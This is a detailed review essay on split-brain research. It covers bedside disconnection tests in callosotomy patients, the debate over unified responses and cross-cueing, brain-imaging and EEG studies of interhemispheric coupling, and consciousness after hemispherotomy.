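For many years, researchers had to rely on surgeons' notes of what they had cut, and the notes were sometimes wrong. In the 1970s, two of four patients with supposedly complete callosotomies could transfer visual information between the hemispheres. The researchers suggested that the anterior commissure was carrying it. Gazzaniga reports that a later scan of one of the supposedly split patients, J.Kn., showed an intact splenium.

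Bekir and colleagues tested four German patients and knew from scans how much of the callosum each had left. Surgeons had cut the whole callosum in TJ, LJ and NR, but had left about 1 cm of the splenium in BT for technical reasons. All four were right-handed, had language in the left hemisphere, and kept the smaller commissures. On the standard map of the callosum, the splenium carries visual information and fibres further forward carry touch. BT should therefore have passed the visual tests and failed the others.

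The tests needed little equipment:

- **Counting fingers.** The patient looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up on one side. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In another version, the experimenter held up fingers on both sides and the patient said whether the numbers matched, so chance was 50%.
- **Locating a touch.** The experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. NR and TJ pointed with the thumb to one of four fingers, so chance was 25%. BT and LJ raised one of five fingers, so it was 20%.
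- **Naming objects.** The blindfolded patient felt common objects, such as scissors or a spoon, with one hand and named them. Bekir and colleagues set chance at 20% because there were five objects.
- **Copying patterns.** The patient arranged coloured cubes to match a picture, using one hand at a time. Earlier patients had done this better with the left hand, so left-hand trials counted as uncrossed.
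- **Making gestures.** With eyes closed, the patient followed spoken instructions such as "thumbs up", using one hand at a time.

The last two tests have no clear chance level, so Bekir and colleagues compared the hands with each other. Where the table gives two scores, the uncrossed score comes first.

| Test | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers: right side, left side | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | No score |
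| Same number on both sides? | 9/10 | 4/10 | No score | 2/4 |
| Locating a touch: same hand, other hand | 10/10, 10/10 | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Naming objects: right hand, left hand | 5/5, 4/5 | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |
| Copying patterns: left hand, right hand | 8/8, 8/8 | 8/8, 8/8 | 5/6, 0/2 | No score |
| Making gestures: right hand, left hand | 6/6, 6/6 | 6/6, 5/6 | 3/3, 4/12 | 3/4, 0/3 |

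Bekir and colleagues also calculated a disconnection score, the proportion correct on uncrossed trials minus the proportion correct on crossed trials. A score of 0 means that crossing made no difference, and a score of 1 means perfect performance on uncrossed trials and complete failure on crossed ones. For TJ's touch test:

26/26 − 4/30 = 1.00 − 0.13 = 0.87

For BT it was 10/10 − 10/10 = 0. The same sum gives 0.75 for LJ and 0.50 for NR.

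When the experimenter put an object in TJ's left hand, she said that she felt nothing. But she had located every touch on that hand when she could answer with the same hand, so it was not numb. She followed only 4 of 12 spoken instructions with her left hand, but copied all 9 gestures the experimenter showed her.

She also seemed to show the interpreter at work. Using her right hand, she could not even arrange four cubes in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly completed most of the patterns.

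### How far the scores can be trusted

Bekir and colleagues diagnose a disconnection on a test if the patient beats chance on uncrossed trials and does not beat chance on crossed ones. This rule is risky with so few trials, because a patient who isn't guessing can still fail to beat chance. For example, a patient might be able to count fingers correctly on the left 80% of the time. In three trials, only a perfect score would count as better than chance. She would miss it nearly half the time, and the rule would then label her disconnected.

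A single object can decide whether a patient counts as connected or disconnected. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which gives a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so he counts as disconnected, while BT named four of five and counts as connected. Bekir and colleagues mention an earlier report that describes a patient, D.B., as disconnected on this kind of test although she named objects in her left hand 75% of the time.

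The 20% chance level for naming is also doubtful because it assumes that NR was guessing from the five objects in the test. Someone who did not know which objects to expect would hardly ever name a hidden fork by luck, so three correct answers would be strong evidence that information was reaching speech. If NR had learned the set from his right-hand trials, 20% would be more reasonable, but a slight cue from one hemisphere to the other might then have been enough to identify an object.

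The experimenters ended some tests early when a patient was struggling, so a patient who began badly had no chance to improve. The contrast between patients may therefore be less clear than it looks. TJ had only one left-hand naming trial, and even a correct answer would not have shown better-than-chance performance, because a guess would be right one time in five.

The summary scores are also not fully independent. Finger counting supplies the whole visual score and part of the speech score, so one bad result counts in both. The patients always counted aloud, so a failure on the left might reflect poor vision on that side. Bekir and colleagues suggest having patients also answer with the left hand, which would provide the missing uncrossed trials.

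The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly fix their predictions and analysis in advance. Bekir and colleagues present BT's success as contrary to their prediction, but they also explain that he surprised them in his first bedside tests, before they looked closely at his scan. The prediction is therefore better understood as what the standard map of the callosum implies, rather than a forecast made before anyone had seen how he performed.

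None of this weakens the main comparison much. TJ located all 26 touches within a hand but only 4 of 30 across hands, a gap too large to be plausibly due to bad luck. Guessing would produce BT's ten correct answers across hands about once in ten million attempts. The patients were also blindfolded for the touch test, so they could not help themselves by glancing to the side, as they might in finger counting. The evidence from NR is much less secure, because scores as far apart as his 7/8 and 3/8 would occur about 12% of the time even if crossing made no difference to him.

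The complete cuts therefore seem to have really disconnected the hemispheres in at least TJ, though this is less certain for the others. This agrees with earlier tests of J.W., who located touches well with the hand that was touched but failed with the other hand, whichever hand was touched.

### Whether time explains BT's results

BT differed from the other patients in his splenium, but his brain had also had much longer to reorganise between surgery and testing. He had his first tests 70 months after surgery and the full set at about 87 months, whereas TJ was tested at 34 months, LJ at 26 and NR at only six.

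Time alone is unlikely to be the explanation. J.W. still failed the touch test five years after his callosotomy was complete, and Gazzaniga saw no change in his performance over that period. Among the three German patients with complete cuts, NR had the least time to recover and showed the mildest signs, though he was also by far the youngest.

More plausibly, BT needed both time and the remaining fibres. J.Kn., whose splenium was intact, could transfer visual information but not touch, and his tests probably took place within a year of surgery. Another patient with only the splenium left had selective difficulties when researchers tested him two to six months after the operation. If such patients recover gradually, BT may show how they function six years later. Santander and colleagues also found widespread links between the hemispheres in scans of BT's group of partial callosotomy patients.

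But nobody tested BT in the years just after his surgery, so it is unclear whether he recovered from a disconnection syndrome or never had one. The tests at 70 and 87 months gave the same results, which shows only that his abilities were stable by then. Showing a recovery would require testing one patient repeatedly, starting soon after surgery.

The location of the surviving fibres seems to matter more than their number. Gazzaniga tested a woman, E.B., who had lost only the back half of her callosum. Two years after surgery, she could not name objects in her left hand, and she could match touches from her right hand to her left but not from left to right. She had kept far more of the callosum than BT, but not the splenium. Animal studies that Sperry cited in 1977 had already found that a one-centimetre strand at the back was enough to combine information from the two sides, although a centimetre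 is a larger share of a smaller brain.

V.P. is harder to explain this way. She had kept some fibres in the splenium as well as at the front, but she could only guess when comparing circles across the midline. She could tell whether words on opposite sides rhymed only when they also looked alike, as "tire" and "fire" do. Bekir and colleagues suggest that a remnant may need to be a certain size before the brain can reorganise around it, and V.P.'s may have been too small. A size threshold would explain both patients, but with so few cases it is easy to choose one that fits.

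It is also unclear what BT's splenium carries. P.S. had no callosum left, but over the years he became able to convey the identity of almost anything he could name from one hemisphere to the other. He still could not compare faces or nonsense figures across the midline. He also confused words that sound the same, so that "rows" on one side might become "rose" on the other, which suggests that he was transferring the sound of a name rather than what he had seen. BT might likewise be transferring a description, such as "tip of the index finger", rather than the feeling of the touch. Asking BT to match nonsense shapes by touch, one in each hand, would be a good test because he would have no ready names for them.

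## Experiments in which split-brain patients responded as one

On the textbook account of the split brain, a patient can report a picture on her right only in speech or with her right hand, and a picture on her left only with her left hand. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of how she answers depends on where the picture is. *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017) explains that earlier researchers had described this pattern without measuring its size, so nobody could say whether it was complete, as it should be if the hemispheres share nothing, or large but partial.

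### Two patients who could answer either way

In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues looked for the interaction in two patients, DDC and DDV, and did not find it. Scans confirmed that both patients had a completely severed corpus callosum. DDC had also lost most of his anterior commissure, but he had no other brain damage and his IQ was in the normal range. The science blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* that both operations had taken place decades earlier.

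*Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* (Jarrett, 2017) describes five experiments that the researchers ran over several years. In some tasks the patients indicated whether or where something had appeared on a screen. In others they matched the tilt of a rectangle, or matched a picture to a sample or a word. They answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud, and an eye tracker checked that they were looking at the centre. They had to choose an answer every time, even if they said they had seen nothing.

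Both patients could tell when something appeared anywhere in view, and they reported its location, tilt and identity well above chance, on both sides and with all three ways of answering. The side still affected how well they did. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was better at matching pictures to a sample when they appeared on the left, and far better at matching them to words when they appeared on the right. He kept the left-side advantage even when he answered aloud or with his right hand, though on the textbook account it should have disappeared.

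The patients also rated their confidence, because people can sometimes point correctly at things they are not aware of seeing. Even on the trials where they were most confident, how they answered made no difference. In a University of Amsterdam statement, Yair Pinto, who led the study, said the results surprised him so much that he repeated the experiments several times.

Patients can score well above chance even if only some of the information passes between their hemispheres. Someone who knows the answers to half of a set of questions with two possible answers, and guesses the rest, will get about 75% right. The results are good evidence that the hemispheres of these two patients were not completely isolated, but weaker evidence that they shared information as freely as other people's do.

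The patients did not respond as one when comparing shapes. They could say whether two shapes matched if both were on the same side of their view, but not if there was one on each side. In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), Pinto, de Haan and Lamme called this combination of unified responses and failed comparisons "conscious unity, split perception". On their model, one person sees the whole view and controls the whole body, but the left and right halves of the view never merge. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film with the sound out of sync. They also allow that two subjects who had learned to coordinate their answers could produce the same scores.

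DDC and DDV said that they saw their entire field of view, controlled their whole body and had noticed no second agent since the operation. These reports are weak evidence about a hemisphere that may be unable to speak.

### Older findings that fit

Earlier researchers had reported parts of this pattern. In 1994, Eviatar and Zaidel showed split-brain patients upper- and lower-case letters on the left or right side of the visual field. The patients did well at identifying letters on either side with either hand, including an A on the left with the right hand, but they mostly failed to compare the same letters when one appeared on each side.

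In 1972, Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry showed patients pictures that joined the left half of one face to the right half of another, so that each hemisphere saw half of a different person. When asked to name the face, patients mostly named the person shown on the right. They mostly chose the person on the left when they had to point to a matching face, whichever hand they used. The right hand therefore often pointed to a face that only the right hemisphere had seen.

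Patients can make some comparisons across the midline. When two tilted lines appear on opposite sides with a gap between them, patients can judge accurately whether the lines would join up or run parallel. They also see apparent motion, in which two dots flashed in quick succession look like one dot moving. With the dots 2 to 14 degrees apart on opposite sides of the midline, patients could distinguish this effect from dots that appeared together or too far apart in time. (A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.) Both tasks depend on where and when things appear, whereas telling a square from a triangle requires information about shape. This suggests that information about position and timing crosses the midline more easily than information about shape.

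De Haan and colleagues reported in 2020 that every split-brain patient tested so far could detect and locate things anywhere in view. They suggest that when earlier patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, some may have meant they could not identify or name what was there. This explanation is plausible for vision but harder to apply to TJ, the German patient who said she felt nothing in her left hand and could hardly ever locate a touch across her hands.

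Outside the laboratory, patients show what Joseph Bogen called "social ordinariness". Apart from some odd incidents soon after surgery, they behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged. A conscious but mute right hemisphere seems unlikely to have gone unnoticed for years, but nobody has systematically observed how these patients behave at home. In daily life they move their eyes and heads freely, so both hemispheres can see nearly everything. Even if each patient contained two subjects, the two would share a body, a history and a view of their surroundings, so they might seldom have reason to disagree.

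### Transfer below the cortex

Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga replied to the Amsterdam study in 2017. They argued that two separate conscious hemispheres could have produced its results by cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere informs the other through outward signs. Pinto and colleagues answered in a letter, *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017). Volz, Hillyard and colleagues defended cross-cueing in *Unifying control over the body* (2018) and added two other explanations. One was that information crosses between the hemispheres through the structures below the cortex that surgeons leave intact.

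In 1968, Trevarthen concluded from work on split-brain monkeys that visual pathways to the midbrain might carry the location of objects from one hemisphere to the other. These pathways help an animal orient itself in space. Savazzi and colleagues later found evidence in people that the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, helps pass visual information between the hemispheres.

This would explain why patients are so good at locating things, since the midbrain pathways seem to carry rough positions and little detail. It explains less well how they identify things, and the two sides disagree about what the 2017 data show on this point. Volz and colleagues write that when the "wrong" hemisphere had to answer, the patient could report a picture's location but not its identity. Pinto, Neville and colleagues report that identification was well above chance however the patients answered. The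 disagreement matters because what a picture shows is much harder to convey by any indirect route than where it is.

The German patients are also a problem for this explanation. Bekir and colleagues point out that all four had intact pathways below the cortex, yet the three with complete cuts still showed a disconnection syndrome. Intact pathways are evidently not enough to prevent the syndrome. People may need years to learn to use them, or the pathways may carry too little information for the tests these patients took.

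### One hemisphere moving both arms

When patients answer by hand, information may not need to cross between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, so the right hemisphere, which processes a dot on the left, might move whichever arm the experimenter asked the patient to use. Scores would then depend on which side of the screen the dot appeared on, not on which hand the patient used, as they did in Amsterdam.

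Electrodes placed in patients' brains before epilepsy surgery have recorded similar signals for movements of either arm. Kingstone and Gazzaniga showed in 1995 how control of one hand by both hemispheres can mislead an experimenter. When they showed "bow" to one of J.W.'s hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the two ideas. But when they showed "hot" to one hemisphere and "dog" to the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. It had apparently drawn what each hemisphere saw, one after the other.

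Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, dismiss the explanation, arguing that there is very little evidence that a hemisphere can control the fine movements needed for pointing with the hand on its own side. That seems too quick, since experiments in the 1960s suggested that either hemisphere could direct either hand in simple pointing tasks. A fairer criticism is that the electrode recordings come from people with connected hemispheres, so they do not show what one hemisphere can do alone.

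The explanation also cannot account for speech, as Volz and colleagues acknowledge. DDC and DDV gave accurate spoken answers about things on their left. Either the left hemisphere received information about these things, or the right hemisphere produced some of the speech.

### Cross-cueing

Volz and colleagues think an eye or facial movement too small for an observer to see could signal to one hemisphere where the other had seen something. Cues might also indicate which of a few familiar items had appeared. The best example is L.B., whom Gazzaniga and Hillyard tested in 1971. He could correctly name digits from 2 to 9 that they flashed on his left, but his response time increased linearly with the size of the number. He said that he counted silently until one number "stood out". It was unclear whether tiny muscle movements carried the information or whether it crossed between the hemispheres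 inside his head.

Pinto's side has three main objections:

- **Patients have no reason to learn such tricks.** Ordinary eye and head movements already show both hemispheres the whole scene. Volz and colleagues reply that a driver has to react when something appears suddenly on one side, and that these patients had had many years to practise.
- **A cue carries too little information.** Pinto and colleagues put the limit at about one bit, enough to answer a single yes-or-no question, and say that most of their tasks needed more. But picking one digit out of eight takes three bits, and L.B. managed it. If he did it by cueing, the limit is too low.
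- **Cueing should take time.** When patients indicated a location by hand, they were not significantly slower if the picture had gone to the "wrong" hemisphere. Volz and colleagues answer that long practice could have made cueing fast. Control of the arm by the hemisphere on the same side would also remove the delay.

The times for spoken answers would be more informative, because control of the arm could not explain them. Volz and colleagues complain that the Amsterdam group did not report them. In the 1971 experiments, L.B. and another patient took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to say which of two numbers had appeared when it was on the left. But Johnson (1980) found that four split-brain patients categorised things, for instance as odd or even, equally fast on both sides. They were slower on the left only when they had to name what they saw, and even then not for faces. Some kinds of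 information may cross quickly between the hemispheres, so equal times on a simple two-way task would not show that the hemispheres were working as one.

Cross-cueing is difficult to test because, if cues can be invisible and almost instant, they could explain nearly any success. Volz and colleagues suggest recording eye movements and muscle activity throughout the experiment, which would at least make the idea possible to refute.

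Pinto's critics also cite tests in which split-brain patients do better than people with an intact callosum. In 1985, Holtzman and Gazzaniga found that patients could remember two different sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which people with an intact callosum could not do. In 1994, Luck and colleagues found that patients located a target about twice as fast when the items were divided between the two sides. Pinto's group replied that people with an intact callosum sometimes benefit from such a division too. Those in Luck's experiment did not. These results are good reasons to think that the hemispheres process visual information separately. Pinto's group accepts this and disputes only that each hemisphere has its own conscious agent.

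### Confident guesses and a second look

If DDC can report what is on his left and on his right, it is strange that he cannot compare the two. Pinto and colleagues tried to explain this with two further experiments. In the first, two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, either on the same side or on opposite sides. DDC said whether they matched and rated his confidence from 1 to 3.

He did better than chance only when the shapes were on the same side of the centre. Yet he gave the highest confidence rating on 52% of the opposite-side trials and only 21% of the same-side trials, and he said the task was much easier when the shapes were on opposite sides. He seems not to have known that he was guessing. This makes confidence a less reliable sign of conscious perception than the 2017 study assumed, although the answers in that study were also accurate.

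In the second experiment, the items appeared one at a time. A square or circle appeared on one side and, after a pause, a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other. DDC had to choose "X" if the second item was an X, and recall the shape if it was a question mark. He answered aloud, and was right on 80.8% of trials when the two items were on opposite sides and 74.2% when they were on the same side.

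Pinto and colleagues conclude that the brain has two ways of combining the two halves of the visual field. DDC has lost the fast, automatic one, which runs through the splenium, but still has a slower, deliberate one, which may carry something more abstract than an image, such as the idea of a circle or the word "circle". P.S., the boy who answered with Scrabble letters, seems to have transferred the sounds of names in a similar way.

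The evidence for the second route is weaker than these scores suggest, because DDC could answer an X without remembering anything. On question-mark trials alone, he was right 68.7% of the time across sides and 58.7% within a side. His recollection was clearly not "almost perfect", although Pinto and colleagues call it that. If he always knew that he had seen a question mark, he had only two shapes to choose from and would be right half the time by guessing. With at most 48 trials of each kind, 58.7% is not clearly better than guessing, though 68.7% probably is.

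The task also required very little information to pass between the hemispheres. With the shape on the left and the question mark on the right, the left hemisphere needed to learn only whether the shape was a square or a circle, which is one bit of information. Pinto's group thinks a cue could carry that much, but argues that one hemisphere would have to seek a cue from the other on half of the trials, and that the patient would notice this. That is reasonable, since L.B. did notice his counting, but patients may not notice every cue they use.

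### The German patients take a version of the same test

In March 2026, both sides spoke at a symposium whose abstracts appear in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Michael Miller of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported that some of the German patients showed no sign of a unified control system when they took a computerised version of the 2017 task with eye tracking.

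Miller has published this result only as a conference abstract, which gives no scores and doesn't make clear how many patients took the test or how they answered. The group's full paper, from December 2025, covers only the bedside tests, in which Bekir and colleagues had already found "no behavioral evidence of motor unity". They suggested that cross-cueing might explain the Amsterdam results. The retest seriously challenges Pinto's finding, but nobody outside the group can yet judge how strong the challenge is.

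Edward de Haan defended the earlier finding in the same session, in nearly the same words as the 2017 paper. However, the group concluded in 2017 that cutting the connections "does not create" two conscious perceivers, while de Haan said in 2026 that it does "not necessarily" create two conscious agents.

Differences in eye tracking alone are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both groups used it. Poor gaze control can produce false successes, but not easily failures like those of the German patients. In their 2023 experiments, Pinto and colleagues discarded any trial in which DDC's eyes moved more than 1.31 degrees sideways before the shapes disappeared. Glances are therefore an unlikely explanation for his scores in those experiments, but eye movements after the shapes disappeared could still have served as cues.

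The bedside tests differed from Pinto's in important ways. The German patients located touches with a thumb or finger, which the opposite hemisphere mainly controls, whereas pointing at a screen also uses the upper arm. They also had to name objects they could not see, which is harder than choosing from a few options, where a vague hint may be enough. The same patient could therefore pass Pinto's tests and fail the bedside ones. But these differences cannot be the whole explanation if Miller's version was close to the original. De Haan and other members of the Amsterdam group also reported in 2020 that split-brain patients could detect and locate touches much as they did pictures.

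The remaining possibility is that DDC did better because of some difference between the patients. Handedness may matter, since it affects how much language the right hemisphere has. Some patients also develop speech in the right hemisphere years after surgery, which would let them describe things on the left without any transfer between the hemispheres. The anterior commissure does not explain the difference, because DDC had lost most of his and the German patients had kept theirs.

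The most obvious difference is time since surgery. DDC and DDV had lived with divided hemispheres for decades, while the three German patients with complete cuts took their bedside tests between six months and three years after surgery. Jarrett raises the possibility that the classic split is real but temporary. Recovery would have to be slow, or happen only in some people, because J.W. still failed the touch test after five years. If time explains the difference, TJ and LJ should gradually come to perform like DDC, which could be tested by repeating Pinto's task with them every few years.

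## Brain recordings after hemispheres are cut apart, isolated or removed

Brain recordings, unlike behavioural tests, do not require a patient to say or do anything. Researchers can therefore use them to measure how closely two hemispheres still work together, and to examine a hemisphere that no longer controls any part of the body.

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which depend on the activity of nearby neurons. In a resting-state scan, a person lies still for about ten minutes without a task, and researchers compare the signals from different brain regions. The correlation between two signals is close to 1 if they rise and fall together, close to 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Researchers call this correlation functional connectivity, or coupling. In most people, matching regions of the left and right hemispheres are strongly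 coupled.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes in brain activity much faster than functional MRI and can detect the large, slow waves, about one per second, typical of deep sleep.

Neither method detects consciousness. Researchers interpret recordings by comparing them with what people report, for example by waking sleepers and asking whether they were dreaming. Coupling is an especially uncertain sign of consciousness. It can persist in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep, as Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*. It can even appear where no nerve fibres remain to carry it. Discover's *Functional connectivity between surgically disconnected brain regions* describes five patients whose surgeons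 had disconnected the tip of one temporal lobe. David Warren and colleagues still found weak coupling between that tissue and distant regions, most likely because of changes in the blood vessels.

### Coupling after callosotomy

Santander and colleagues scanned six callosotomy patients with functional MRI and compared the results with scans of 100 healthy adults, according to *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025). Four patients had lost the whole callosum. One of the others had kept about 62% of it, while BT, who passed the bedside tests, had kept only about 10%. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) explains that BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested.

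The researchers correlated signals from the two sides of the brain and checked whether each network of regions spanned both hemispheres. They also compared how activity on each side changed from moment to moment. In the four patients with complete cuts, most networks stayed largely within one hemisphere, and activity on the two sides was not synchronised. The two patients with partial cuts had nearly the same results as the healthy adults. BT's networks for attention, sensation and higher thought all spanned both hemispheres, although his remaining fibres probably join mainly visual areas.

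However, coupling and the exchange of information do not always go together. Some networks for sensation and movement stayed coupled in the patients with complete cuts, even though these patients failed the bedside tests. To look for an explanation, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and while they watched 15 minutes of film (*Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*). Coupling between the hemispheres increased during the film, and not only in networks for sensation and movement.

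Both hemispheres were receiving the film's pictures and sounds at the same moment, so their activity rose and fell together even though no nerve fibres had been restored. Two strangers who started the same film at the same time in different cities would probably show some coupling too. Coupled hemispheres may therefore share only what they see and hear.

Roland, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity*, scanned 22 epilepsy patients before surgery to cut the corpus callosum and again the day after, so each patient served as their own control. In the 16 patients with complete cuts, coupling between matching regions of the left and right frontal and parietal lobes fell almost to zero, but some remained between the main areas for vision, touch and movement. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a study of six callosotomy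 patients, describes a similar pattern, with sensory networks often active on both sides and networks for more complex functions often on only one.

The other six patients in Roland's group had partial cuts that spared the splenium. The day after surgery, their visual areas were still coupled, but their areas for touch and movement had lost coupling much as after a complete cut. BT had normal coupling in his sensory networks six years after a similar operation, which suggests that his brain had reorganised. Michael Miller, one of the researchers who studied him, told Fernandez that signals seemed to take an unusual route from the front of the brain to the back, where they might cross on the surviving fibres. Roland and colleagues had already proposed a similar detour to explain why frontal regions kept some coupling after partial cuts.

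But when Roland's group rescanned three patients two to seven years after surgery, none had recovered any coupling. Two had complete cuts and so had no remnant to reorganise around. The third had a partial cut at age two and was sedated for the second scan at age four. These cases are weak grounds for ruling out recovery in an adult like BT. Miller suspects the reorganisation happens in the first year, and his team has begun to follow patients over time.

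EEG has not yet shown such a clear contrast. *Interhemispheric EEG connectivity before and after callosotomy* (Skinner, Volz and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from three patients, including BT. In all but one recording, electrodes on the same side of the head shared more of their signal than electrodes on opposite sides. The exception was LJ's recording 57 days after a complete callosotomy, when one might have expected the difference to be largest. There were only three patients and all the differences were small, so the recordings neither support nor undermine the functional MRI results.

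Miller has suggested that BT's case "could be direct evidence" that a critical section at the back of the callosum is enough for unified consciousness. That is too strong, because neither BT's tests nor his scans measured whether his experiences are phenomenally unified. His behaviour shows access unity on the tests he took, and his scans show coupling. It is reasonable to infer phenomenal unity from these results.

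Uddin and colleagues scanned a patient four decades after a complete commissurotomy, and their results are harder to explain than BT's. The patient's resting networks still spanned both hemispheres, and coupling across the midline was within the normal range in two of the three regions they examined. They concluded that structures below the cortex can help coordinate the hemispheres.

The group that scanned BT simulated callosal cuts in the wiring of healthy brains and concluded, in an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that the links below the cortex are not enough to support widespread coupling. Their model does not rule out slow changes over forty years, and no patient in the other studies had had that long. Shared sensations or blood flow might also explain some of the coupling in Uddin's patient. The case is good evidence that two-sided networks can exist without the major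 commissures, but it doesn't show how much information passed between the hemispheres.

### People born without a corpus callosum

People born without a corpus callosum, a condition called callosal agenesis, usually do not have a disconnection syndrome. *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* (2011) compared eight adults with the condition, all of normal intelligence, with eight matched controls. Coupling between matching left and right brain regions was equally strong in the two groups, and almost all the usual networks were present on both sides.

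In *Corpus callosum dysgenesis causes novel patterns of structural and functional brain connectivity* (2021), Szczupak, Ferraz and colleagues traced nerve fibres as well as measuring coupling. Their patients with complete agenesis had very few fibres crossing between the hemispheres, but the same pairs of regions were coupled as in 45 healthy people. However, a correlation of only 0.1 counted as a link, and the comparison included only links that everyone in a group shared, so coupling could have been weaker in the patients without affecting the result.

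Other studies have found differences in people born without a callosum. *Functional Integration Between the Two Brain Hemispheres*, a review, cites one study that found weaker coupling between motor areas and between auditory areas, and another that found striking losses elsewhere. In *The Role of Corpus Callosum Development in Functional Connectivity and Cognitive Processing*, recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed reduced synchrony in several regions, and synchrony was related to how fast people processed words. Being born without a callosum has drawbacks, even if it rarely separates the hemispheres as surgery does.

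The likely explanation is that a developing brain grows other routes. Scans of people with malformed callosa show abnormal bundles that cross through the midbrain and the lower forebrain and join the parietal lobes, which would allow information about touch to pass between the hemispheres. Van Meer, Houtman and colleagues (2016), in *Interhemispheric Connections between the Primary Visual Cortical Areas via the Anterior Commissure*, describe another route, between the visual areas. An adult who has a callosotomy loses the main route after the brain has developed around it. A missing callosum is therefore a poor reason by itself to count two subjects in one skull. A stronger argument would have to rest on what the hemispheres can no longer share.

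### Living with one hemisphere

The argument from fission relies on people who live with only one working hemisphere. They are plainly conscious, but their abilities vary widely.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, report IQ scores for 22 people who had undergone hemispherotomy. The scores ranged from 47 to 102, with a median of 77, compared with a population average of 100. Surgery may not have caused the low scores, because most of these people had had brain damage since early childhood and the study gives no scores from before their operations. One woman had developed Rasmussen encephalitis at six, and surgeons disconnected her left hemisphere when she was 18. She later scored 68 on the verbal part of the test but 100 on the part that measures perception and speed, which suggests that a right hemisphere can support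 a good deal of thought even when its language is limited.

*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes MA, a boy whose seizures began at 13. Surgeons disconnected his right hemisphere less than a year later. At 17 he was attending an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, although he was weak on one side of his body and blind in half of his field of view. Early transfer of functions to the healthy hemisphere helps many patients, but it is much less likely to explain MA's recovery because his seizures began so late.

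*Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a previously healthy Danish man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere to a stroke at 39. Three years later he went back to part-time work as a graphic designer. At 45 he was fully alert, spoke fluently and scored 26 out of 30 on a general test of thinking and memory. He scored only 8 out of 20 on a test of recognising incomplete pictures, where the normal average is 13.

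His case is strong evidence that half the cortex can sustain a subject after the other half is lost in adulthood. It is weaker evidence that he kept enough of his psychology to meet Parfit's standard, because the tests measured abilities such as attention and learning new words, and nobody had assessed his memories or character before the stroke. His return to skilled work suggests that he kept much of his psychology.

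MA and the Danish man both kept the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech. The Wada test, done before epilepsy surgery, can provide evidence about either hemisphere. A doctor injects a short-acting anaesthetic into an artery that supplies much of one hemisphere, usually to find out which side supports language, and for a few minutes the patient has to rely mainly on the other. When the drug reaches the side that controls speech, the patient typically cannot talk, so doctors have to judge awareness from gestures and other responses.

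Colombo and colleagues cite studies of the Wada test, hemispherectomy and brain injury as evidence that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness. The Wada test is especially useful because the waking hemisphere has no time to reorganise. But the anaesthetic does not reach all of the opposite hemisphere, since other arteries supply some of it, and a patient who cannot speak can tell the doctor little about the experience.

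All of these people keep a brainstem, and those who have had hemispherotomies also keep other structures below the cortex, so none of them lives on exactly half a brain. In MA and a younger patient, JJ, activity in the two halves of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, was more closely coupled than in healthy children. The evidence supports the claim that one cerebral hemisphere is enough when the structures beneath it are working. It does not support the claim that a person would survive if that hemisphere were connected to somebody else's brainstem, as McMahan's version of fission requires.

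### Sleep-like waves in the isolated hemisphere

After a hemispherotomy, the isolated hemisphere receives no signals from the senses, except sometimes smell. If it had experiences, they would resemble dreams that nobody could report. Researchers call this possible isolated consciousness an "island of awareness".

Colombo and colleagues looked for one with EEG. They analysed recordings of ten awake children, made up to a year before surgery and again about 7 to 35 months after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. A specialist removed every stretch of recording with signs of epileptic activity, leaving about 4 to 13 minutes per recording.

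The main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the strength of the signal falls as its frequency rises. If power P at frequency f follows the rule

P = c × f^k,

then k is the exponent and c is a constant. When k is −2, doubling the frequency reduces the power to a quarter. When k is −3, it reduces the power to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity makes up more of the signal, as it does in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

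After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The researchers compared it with values from 44 other children, recorded awake and during a nap. On average, the exponent in the disconnected cortex was between the values for N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while in the opposite hemisphere it was close to the waking values. In nine of the ten children, the exponent in the disconnected cortex was outside the range for waking children, and in the tenth it was lower than in all but one waking child.

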